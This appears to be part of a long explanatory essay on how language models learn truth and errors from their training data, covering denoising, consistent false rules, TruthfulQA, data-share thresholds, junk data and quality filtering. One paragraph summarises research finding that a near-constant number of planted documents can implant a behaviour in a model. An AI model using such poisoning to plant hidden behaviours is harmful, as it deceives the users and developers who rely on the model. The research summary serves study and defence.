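Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can outperform all of its sources. In denoising, independent errors cancel out, as in the chess paper. Selection is possible when sources know different subjects and write more about what they know. In generalisation, the model combines facts from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

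Their experiments used a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "the capital of X is Y". They took its structure from a real database and invented the names, so that no model could have seen the facts in earlier training. For the denoising test, each simulated expert knew a random share of the facts and had a false belief in place of each of the rest, such as the wrong country for a person's birthplace. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text generated by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0.

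The number of experts matters because a small group can be wrong by chance. Suppose that each expert is right 20% of the time and that no two ever make the same error. The right answer is then the most common whenever at least two experts know it. If only one does, it ties with all the others and has an equal chance of being picked. The right answer is therefore chosen about 34% of the time with five experts and about 93% of the time with 20. On an obscure subject with only a handful of writers, the most common answer is much less reliable, even if none of them copy each other.

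Selection can make a model more accurate than any of the people it learned from, even at temperature 1, if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about chemistry 20% of the time, and a chemist has the opposite record. Each would score 55% on a test split equally between the two subjects. A model trained on their writing and sampled at temperature 1 would score 76% if each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, 55% if each wrote half the text on both subjects, and 34% if each wrote 80% of the text on the other's subject.

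Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$, as

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the expected score of expert $a$ on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the text on that question by expert $a$. In words, the better expert on a question must tend to write more of the text about it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at both subjects and wrote more about both, it would hold, but the model could still not beat the lawyer at temperature 1.

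In the selection experiment, each expert was right about only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to what they knew. But even the least strict experts wrote down only a fifth of the facts in areas where they knew nothing, and most people on the internet are less selective than that. It seems likely that chemists write most of the text about obscure reactions, because hardly anyone else wants to, while many confident amateurs write about diet and politics.

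The questions testing generalisation required combining two facts, such as a person's country of birth and that country's official language. One expert knew the birthplace and another knew the language, but no expert knew both. A model with a billion parameters learned the single facts almost perfectly. It could combine facts from different experts only 34% of the time, even after training on 80,000 examples that combined facts known to the same expert. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer to the second half of the question, would give about 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score from 34% to 37%.

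When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it was right over 60% of the time. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into selection, because the model only has to recall one fact after another. So in this setting a model can go beyond the knowledge of any one source, but much less easily than it can cancel errors. The second premise doesn't really apply to such questions, since the training data contains no answer to them, common or uncommon.

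### Errors that follow a rule

People who are wrong often learned their mistake from the same source. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with consistent ones at the same frequency. This is a single-author preprint, and in the current version Krestnikov withdraws several claims made in the first.

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with worked solutions. In the main dataset, every problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the errors were random, such as $2x + 11$ instead of $2x + 15$. In the other they followed a consistent false rule, such as always expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab + c$. A model that reproduced its data exactly would give half its probability to the correct solution in both versions.

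Researchers usually test whether a model favours correct solutions by pairing each one with a single incorrect solution and counting how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This test is misleading when errors are random. Suppose a model has learned that half of the solutions in its training data are wrong, but can't predict which of 12 possible errors will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. The correct solution is then more probable in every comparison, even though its probability only matches the share of correct solutions in the data.

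Krestnikov's alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his program for making errors could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

A model that matches its data now scores 50%, however many forms the errors can take. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was 59.0%, a preference of 9 points. A second dataset gave a similar share, 59.4%. Comparing the correct solution only with the one error that had appeared in training gave 77.6%, and counting wins gave 87.4%, so these two methods exaggerated the preference three- to fourfold.

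Smaller models showed no preference on the main data. The share was 44.1% at 26 million parameters and 18.6% at 3.5 million. Part of that shortfall is an artefact, because small models assign some probability to errors that never occurred. A 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64.1% even when trained on similar problems without any errors.

Against the consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four model sizes, and closer to 50% when Krestnikov counted only solutions of equal length. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the share stayed within one percentage point of 50%. Training did not filter out the false rule. Krestnikov found one exception, a rule that changed the result of the first multiplication by a fixed amount and left the rest of the working correct. With that rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million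 parameters, and he has no explanation for this.

He found the same with ordinary text. He consistently replaced names in half of a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on the mixture assigned the true version of a paragraph a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. The simple comparison is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

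Models favor a consistent error even more when it outnumbers the truth in the training data. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model gave the false solution more probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons. This rose to 90% of comparisons when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule.

Random errors that outnumber the truth are much less harmful. In two further datasets, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and either two or four times with a random error. A model that matched the data exactly would give the correct solution 33.3% and 20% of the probability. The model with 86 million parameters gave it 44.9% and 36.1%. With four errors, the correct solution beat a wrong one in 76% of comparisons, so the errors did not share the remaining 64% equally. If they had, each would have received 16%, and the correct solution would have been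 the most probable answer by a wide margin even though four out of five solutions in the data were wrong. Krestnikov ran each of these experiments only twice, and he concludes only that the preference for correct solutions does not shrink as errors multiply, not that it grows.

Whether errors are scattered also matters when a model writes its own solutions. At temperature 0, models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule. At 12 million parameters the figures were 46.7% and 31.7%, although Krestnikov's measure showed no preference for the correct solution at that size. A model's most probable answer can be right without such a preference if the remaining probability is spread across many different errors.

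It is less clear why the larger models favoured correct solutions at all. Krestnikov originally theorised that training favours whatever is easier to compress, and one true rule is shorter to write down than a long list of unrelated mistakes. His main evidence was that replacing one false rule with two, and choosing between them at random, raised the correct solution's win rate from 47% to 79%. On the new measure, the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two. He withdrew the claim because the whole increase in win rate came from splitting the probability of a false solution between two rules.

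A later experiment suggests that the correct share falls when errors are predictable. The last digit of a number in the problem determined which error appeared, so a model could learn to predict it. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 43.4% with predictable errors and 54.9% with unpredictable ones. Krestnikov cautions that the drop might reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a pull toward the false one. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than his and train on text that is much less artificial.

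### Popular misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for shared errors in real language models. They wrote the 817 questions that Joshi and colleagues later used, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely to occur in the training text, unlike an ordinary mistake such as a multiplication error. Most of their tests used temperature 0, so each answer was close to the model's most probable one.

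The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models match the training text more closely, including its falsehoods. Larger models did better on questions of the same form that involved no misconception, which supports this explanation.

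The test made the models look somewhat worse than they were, because Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. It also made small models look better, because a model could do well by being vague. Any answer that avoided a false statement counted as truthful, including "no comment". The best model gave answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose among fixed answers, where being vague couldn't help them.

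A model may also repeat a superstition that most people don't believe. People who write about smashing a mirror are often writing about the superstition, so bad luck may be the usual continuation even if few of the writers believe in it. The question itself is a cue in the mixture formula, and Lin and colleagues chose questions that bring up misconceptions.

The finding about size no longer holds. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published in January 2025 by the benchmark's creators, reported that the highest scores now often came from the most capable models. They thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test with two possible answers per question.

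The new version of TruthfulQA was made because of a flaw in the old one. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could pick the right option up to 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. For example, several wrong options might be paraphrases of each other, which makes them easy to rule out. Nearly all models did better on the new version than on the old, so they had probably not been relying on such patterns. But the new version has similar weaknesses. According to *Judging by the cover*, a basic classifier can separate its true answers from its false ones without seeing the question, using six surface features such as word count and the number of negations. High scores on either version are therefore weaker evidence of truthfulness than they seem.

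The test's creators also say that recent base models, with no post-training, seem to improve with size, though they are unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), another single-author preprint, compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, truthfulness on this test first fell as the models got larger and then rose. The turning point varied from about 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Amin puts it at 3.5 billion for the Pythia family, whose largest model has 12 billion. But across all eight Pythia models, truthfulness had an almost perfect negative correlation with scores on a commonsense reasoning test, so any recovery must have been slight. The turning points also can't explain the original result for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. That result may be partly due to the test's creators choosing questions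 that GPT-3 got wrong.

It is not clear why larger base models would recover. They may be better at recognising when a careful writer would be answering. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them and the correct answers during training. Families such as Phi and Qwen3, whose developers selected or generated their training text more carefully, showed no decline at any size Amin tested. However, he notes that he can't fully separate the effect of the data from other changes in Qwen3's training.

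Post-training explains much of the rest. On TruthfulQA, base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which the benchmark's creators attribute to post-training that targets truthfulness. The gains Joshi and colleagues got from fine-tuning on true answers are consistent with this. A popular misconception can remain quite probable in a base model but rarely appear in the answers of the chat model built from it.

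## Why share of the data is not share of influence

The second premise assumes that each source shapes the model in proportion to its share of the text. If so, a source with 1% of the training mix has about 1% of the influence, and careful writers can never have much influence if they supply little of the text. Controlled experiments show that a source's influence can be much smaller or larger than its share. A model can learn almost nothing from a source that supplies a fifth of its text, and a few million tokens can noticeably change its answers even after it has trained on trillions of others.

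### Share, exposures and effect

A source's share is the fraction of training tokens that come from it. An exposure is one appearance of a particular fact during training, in any wording. A source's effect is the difference it makes to the finished model's answers, which researchers can measure by comparing a model trained with the source to one trained without it.

A source's share of the training data does not by itself determine how many times a model trains on it, because developers can repeat text. If a source contains $S$ tokens and makes up a share $r$ of a training run of $T$ tokens, the model trains on the whole source $rT/S$ times. For a collection of 32 million tokens that makes up 10% of a 32-billion-token run, that is 100 times. It is also 100 times if the collection makes up 1% of a run ten times as long.

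The same fact can also appear many times. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) think it plausible that one pass through Wikipedia exposes a model to the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through a large web crawl a million times. Most facts are much rarer, and researchers call them the long tail.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on invented biographies to measure how the number of exposures to each fact affects how much models store. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Ten times the exposures therefore only doubled the stored knowledge, even though the models had no other text to learn.

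### A threshold for learning

Ordinary training data contains a great deal of competing text. More than 95% of the pretraining tokens of OLMo 2, a recent family of models, come from the web, and less than 0.1% come from Wikipedia. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a model can learn from a small source dense with facts.

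They invented 320,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and wrote these facts out in varied sentences. They then mixed the biographies with web pages and trained small models from scratch. In the test, a model received the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and had to complete it exactly. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens each time, gave these results:

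| Biographies' share of the text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would also score about 0.4%, so when the share was 20% the model had learned nothing measurable. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for model size. With the share fixed, recall stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to more than 60%.

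Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues also adjusted the length of training so that the model saw each biography about 400 times at every share. It recalled 0.5% of the facts at a share of 20%, 40% at a share of 40%, and 87% at a share of 80%. Since the number of exposures was the same, the difference came from how much other text surrounded the biographies.

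Whether a model learned simple skills, such as finding the largest of 30 numbers, also depended on a threshold share of the data and a threshold model size. The model has to learn the procedure for this task because there are far too many possible lists to memorise.

Shares of 20% or 40% are much larger than Wikipedia's, but these models were very small by current standards, and the threshold falls as models grow. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on only a billion tokens. Because of the cost, Gu and colleagues did not repeat every experiment with different random seeds.

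### Why learning jumps

Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to how a model allocates its limited capacity. A model of a given size can store only so much information, and its loss is lowest when each bit of capacity is used where it reduces the loss most.

Suppose the biographies make up a share $r$ of the mix, and each fact has a frequency $p$ within them. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the overall loss by $rp$. This reduction is the same for every fact, because all the facts are equally common. One more bit about the web text lowers the loss less and less as capacity grows, because the model first learns the patterns that reduce the loss most. If the loss on web text follows a power law $C + AM^{-\alpha}$ in the capacity $M$, as it roughly does in practice, the next bit lowers the overall loss by $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$.

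An ideal small model therefore spends all its capacity on the web text. The biographies become worth learning only when

$$rp > (1-r)A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}.$$

Beyond that point, further capacity goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all. Recall jumps because every fact has the same value per bit, so they all become worth storing at once. In a real collection, some facts are more common than others, so they would cross the threshold at different points. Gu and colleagues accept that the jump may then be hard to see in the collection as a whole.

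For a single fact with an overall frequency $f = rp$, the threshold at small shares is

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

They tested this with 10,000 biographies of differing frequency. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. They found a similar power law in published models, including the Llama-2 family, using visits to Wikipedia pages as a rough guide to how often facts appear online. That fit is loose enough that when they used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, the plausible range ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

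The model probably had enough space for the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that biographies nearly identical to these contain about 48 bits each, which makes about 15 million bits for 320,000 people. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters could hold 140 million bits. On the capacity account, the model could reduce its loss more by using the space for web text instead.

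Forgetting could produce a similar threshold, because at a low share the model trains on more unrelated text between exposures to a fact. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models with passages inserted at known stages of training, provides evidence that models can forget text that does not appear again. Gu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Chang and colleagues, who tracked how quickly models forget new facts and conjectured that a model may never retain a fact that appears below some frequency. The agreement between the two exponents favours the capacity account, but not decisively, because larger models also forget more slowly. On either account, a model can learn almost nothing from a small source.

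### Getting more from the same share

Given the threshold, discarding some of the good text may be a remedy, odd as that seems. If a source's share of the training data stays fixed, a smaller collection is repeated more often, so the model sees each remaining fact more frequently.

Gu and colleagues tested this on a model with 410 million parameters, with 1.28 million biographies making up 20% of the training data. Trained on the full collection, the model recalled 0.4% of the facts. Recall was 23.5% with a random quarter of the biographies, 37.5% with half, and 39.8% with 56%, but only 1.2% with 62.5%. These figures appear to count facts about the discarded people as wrong, so the model trained on a quarter of the biographies had learned nearly everything it was shown. On tests of general ability, the models trained on part of the collection scored about one percentage point lower than a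 model trained on no biographies, and the model trained on all of it about 0.6 points lower. Raising the share of the full collection to 30% increased that loss to about two points and still left recall no better than guessing.

The other remedy is to restate the facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues took Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 real people and added compact entries with only a name, birth date and occupation. They kept the biographies and compact entries together at 10% of the training mix, but the compact entries used fewer tokens, so the model saw each fact more often. Adding compact entries amounting to a tenth of the original text doubled the frequency of each fact, and the model learned four times as many facts. Adding more of them tripled the frequency, and the model learned 20 times as many.

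### Junk that crowds out knowledge

The web pages in Gu's experiments were selected for educational value and were mostly good, so even good text can crowd out other text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of useless text. One eighth of their training tokens came from invented biographies that were repeated during training. The other seven eighths were junk, drawn from the biographies of 100 million other invented people. Training was too short to cover most of these, so a typical person in the junk appeared once or not at all.

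The table shows how much knowledge the models stored about the useful biographies, as a percentage of what they stored after 100 exposures without junk. For the last column, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography.

| Exposures to useful facts | With junk | With junk and a source token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 300 | 33% | about 100% |
| 600 | 67% | not reported |
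| 1,000 | 77% | not reported |

The run with 1,000 exposures was 80 times as long as the run without junk, and the model still stored less.

The junk text harmed the models by leaving gaps in their knowledge of the useful biographies. This differs from the harm in the popular claim, because the models learned practically nothing from the junk itself, although it made up seven eighths of their training data.

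When seven eighths of the tokens were junk that described the same 1,000 people over and over, the models stored as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. This is probably because a model soon learns to predict 1,000 biographies almost perfectly. The loss on them is then close to zero, so they cause little further adjustment. Junk facts that never recur stay unpredictable, and each one pushes the model toward storing information that has no later use.

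The source token works like the address "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph. The models learned from the training data alone that facts following the token were worth storing. Developers can label real text in a similar way when they curate it.

The experiment probably overstates the harm from some kinds of real junk. Its junk looked exactly like the useful text, so without the token a model could tell them apart only by recognising a name. A page of stock tickers looks nothing like an encyclopedia article, so a model can distinguish those without a token. The experiment also measured memory for facts, and a model that remembers fewer facts doesn't necessarily reason or write worse.

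### Junk posts at the end of training

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial social-media posts damage a model's abilities more broadly. They took four finished chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and continued next-token training on mixtures of junk and control posts from Twitter/X. Each mixture contained about the same number of tokens. They then fine-tuned each model briefly on instructions.

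They defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they contained content such as conspiracy theories, clickbait or spam. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

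The table gives the scores of Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models. "Reasoning" is a set of school science questions that the model answers step by step, and "long text" tests whether the model can find and use information in a long passage. Before the extra training, the model scored 77.2 on reasoning and 93.9 on long text.

| Share of junk | Reasoning, engagement | Long text, engagement | Reasoning, quality | Long text, quality |
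|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

When the junk was popular short posts, more of it generally did more harm, though the first 20% did almost none. When the junk was low-quality posts, the model did about as well at 80% junk as at 0%, and its scores fell only at 100%. If a model simply matched the quality of its typical training text, 80% junk should have lowered its scores substantially.

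Xing and colleagues describe the result as lasting cognitive decline. After training on popular short posts, the model gave most of its wrong answers without reasoning first. It may have learned to be brief from the posts. That can't be the whole explanation, because posts chosen only for being short lowered the reasoning score by 10 points, while posts chosen only for popularity lowered it by nearly 17. It is unclear why popularity matters so much. After further fine-tuning on 50,000 instruction examples, the model was still about 17 points below the original on reasoning.

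Extra controls run by Xing and colleagues make their reasoning result look weaker. When they replaced the tweets with ordinary web pages, the reasoning score fell to 66.6, almost the same as with randomly chosen tweets (66.8). About half of the drop from 77.2 to 57.2 therefore occurred without any tweets. The evidence on long text is better, since that score stayed at 90.3 with web pages but fell to 76.4 with random tweets.

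The learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments during training, also mattered a great deal. A model trained entirely on popular short posts at a tenth of the usual rate scored 87.6 on long text, while a model trained on no junk at ten times the usual rate scored 40.3.

The other models were less affected. Qwen3 4B lost about four points on reasoning and less than one on long text when junk replaced the control posts. Llama's psychopathy score on a personality test was 2.2 originally, 39.7 after training on control posts and 75.7 after training on popular short posts, so even the control posts raised it a lot. None of the other three models scored above 13 after training on any mixture of posts.

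These effects came from about 1.2 million tokens of posts, which each model was trained on three times. Such models are originally trained on 15 trillion tokens or more, so the posts made up less than a millionth of their training data. The posts had a visible effect because they came near the end of training, in a concentrated dose, at a learning rate high enough to change the model. If the same posts had been scattered through pretraining, far more text would have surrounded and followed them. Xing and colleagues say that their proportions of junk are experimental doses, not estimates of what the internet contains, and that posts from other platforms might have different effects.

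### What matters besides share

Deliberate tampering is an extreme case in which a small share of the data has a large effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents needed to implant a behaviour in a model stays nearly constant as the training data grows.

This seems to conflict with *Hubble*, in which models more easily memorised a password that appeared once in a small training mix than the same password in a large one. Model size may explain the difference. *Hubble* compared models of the same size trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, so the extra text only diluted the password. In the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, larger models were trained on larger mixes. A fixed number of documents becomes rarer as the mix grows, but according to the power law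 of Gu and colleagues, a larger model can also learn rarer things, so the two effects would roughly cancel out. This explanation is tentative because memorising a passage and acquiring a behaviour may work differently.

A source's influence also depends on how distinct it is from the rest of the data. In the mixture formula, its weight depends on how well it fits the context, so its share of the whole mix can be misleading. If only one website describes a certain village, it may supply almost everything a model learns about the place, provided the model meets it often enough to learn anything. An equally long website about dieting is one of countless sources on its subject. A source token helps in a similar way, by separating useful text from text that would otherwise look the same.

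Sources with equal shares of the data can also differ in influence because one is more consistent. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model assigned less total probability to wrong solutions when the errors were random than when they followed his main false rules, and it spread that probability over many different errors. Many people who are wrong in different ways can therefore influence a model's most probable answer less than a smaller group who all repeat the same mistake.

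## Choosing, weighting and labelling the training data

The argument's third premise, that most human text is mediocre or worse, is probably true of the raw web. But developers discard most of the raw web, repeat some of the rest, and often add text that other models have written. The quality of most human text therefore doesn't determine the quality of most of the training mix.

### From web crawl to training mix

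Open collections of training text usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its team turned 96 snapshots of this archive into a collection called FineWeb, and then into a smaller one called FineWeb-Edu:

| Step | Tokens remaining |
|---|---|
| Extract the text and drop adult sites, pages not in English and very repetitive pages | 36 trillion |
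| Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Apply simple rules about punctuation, short lines and repeated lines | 15 trillion |
| Keep pages that a classifier scores as educational | 1.3 trillion |

The simple rules are crude. One removed about 10% of the tokens by dropping every page where 12% or fewer of the lines end with punctuation.

The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all the web snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. This left only a tenth of the text in a snapshot from 2013, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than a model trained on the text that had been removed. The remaining tenth contained more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because good pages tend to stay online and turn up again in later snapshots. The team then switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, so a page that stays online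 for ten years can appear in FineWeb many times. This unintentionally gives lasting pages more weight.

Developers also set weights on purpose, especially in a final phase of pretraining on a smaller and more carefully selected mix. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that mathematical text made up 20.8% of the smallest version of OLMo 2's final mix (50 billion tokens), and that the largest version (300 billion tokens) repeated that text four times. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the final phase for OLMo 2's successor used 100 billion tokens, of which 10.7% were synthetic mathematics (text generated by a program or model) and 5% were synthetic instructions with answers. These amounts are small compared with the main phase, but text late in training can have a large effect for its size, as the junk posts did in the experiment by Xing and colleagues.

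Developers can also rewrite training data. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) notes that earlier projects filtered web pages and then had a language model reword them in the style of Wikipedia.

### How a quality classifier works

The classifier discards about 91% of the text that reaches it, the largest share of any step in the FineWeb table. Such a classifier is a program that learns from examples how to score pages, and it has to be small because it must process trillions of tokens.

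In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of filtering a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The best was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half examples of good text and half random web pages. The good examples came from a synthetic set of instructions with answers and from the highest-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The classifier scored every page by how much more it resembled the good examples than the random ones, and the researchers kept the top 10%. After this and the other processing steps, 3.8 trillion tokens remained, or 1.6% of the original pool.

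To measure the gain, they trained otherwise identical models on different selections and tested them on 22 tasks, with scores rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the classifier raised the average from 27.5 to 30.2. With a larger model, they varied the good examples and the share of pages kept:

| Good examples | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
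| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |

The choice of examples mattered more than the threshold, and Wikipedia was a surprisingly poor choice. Replacing a third of the filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and question-and-answer sites also lowered a small model's score, from 31.1 to 29.9, though the same replacement helped when the web text was less carefully filtered. People's judgements of quality were of little use in finding text that improved a model, which suggests that good training text isn't quite the same as text that a discerning reader would admire.

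To build FineWeb-Edu, the team had a language model, Llama 3 70B, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those scores. They kept pages that scored at least 3, about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on these pages scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% when trained on unfiltered FineWeb. The team told Llama to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it might favour highly technical pages. So the filter selected good teaching material for children, which is better than the typical web page but not the best human writing.

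The results of comparing the two collections depend on the set-up. In the tests by Li, Fang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model got 50.8% on MMLU after training on 280 billion tokens of their DCLM text and 37.3% after the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. But *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and other educational tests, while DCLM did better on commonsense questions. Its developers chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. These results are hard to reconcile and suggest that a lead of a few points on one benchmark is weak evidence that one collection is better.

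The overall gain from filtering is much better established. The DCLM model reached 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens, including a final phase on more strictly filtered web text and mathematics. Llama 3 8B got 66% with 15 trillion tokens and 6.6 times as much computation. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result, since a model from a shorter training run scored slightly higher when the researchers removed the MMLU questions and answer options they found in its training text.

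Later pipelines build on both methods. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with one trained partly on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) trains a model on each candidate set of good examples, and uses only the sets that clearly improve the model as good examples for its classifier.

### What the classifiers select

The usual explanation of these gains is that a classifier finds web pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, argue that this is wrong. An ideal classifier gives a page $x$ the score

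$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are how common such a page is among the good examples and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio between them. Suppose that step-by-step explanations make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web, while ordinary news reports make up 5% of both. The classifier ranks the explanations far above the news reports, even though the news reports are more typical of the good examples.

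Nait Saada and colleagues filtered web text using several sets of good examples and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. As the filter became stricter, the models generally did better on school science questions. But beyond some point they usually became worse at predicting the good examples, and with two of the sets they ended up worse at it than a model trained on unfiltered web text. If stricter filtering had been bringing the training text closer to the good examples, the models should have kept getting better at predicting them. The researchers conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text.

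They also report that filtered text can beat the good examples even when there are plenty of them. A model trained on a large "high-quality" set got 50.1% on the science questions, and a model trained on web pages selected with that set as the guide got 53.8%. But the high-quality set was itself the top 20% of web pages from an earlier round of filtering, while the second selection kept only the top 1%. The result shows that a strict filter can beat a loose one, which is less surprising than filtered web pages beating carefully written text.

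Better exam scores also don't necessarily mean better text in general. Many benchmarks consist of questions, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the DCLM classifier's good examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise describe filtering as a way to bring a model closer to the tests researchers use.

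A page's style can also distort the score a classifier gives it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model reword 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose by more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from failing the usual threshold to passing it, which is a lot given that only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens pass without rewording. Some of the rise may be deserved, because a reorganised page can be easier to learn from. But when human raters scored 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of the language model whose grades are used to train such classifiers. These were pages whose scores had changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

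These preferences affect whose writing a model learns from. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier findings that quality classifiers may remove good text in dialects and colloquial language. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better than models trained on FineWeb at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African-American English. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also favoured pages about education and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel. A filter like this increases the average amount of knowledge in the mix, but it may exclude good writing in an informal dialect while keeping bad writing in an encyclopedic style.

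### How much better text is worth

*Scaling Laws Revisited*, by Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), tries to put a number on the value of quality. Researchers already had a formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ in its training text. The new version adds a quality term $Q$:

$$L(N, D, Q) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}} + E.$$

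The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the training text grows or improves. $E$ is the loss that would remain if model size and training text were unlimited. $Q$ is 1 for clean text and 0.75 if a quarter of the documents are corrupted.

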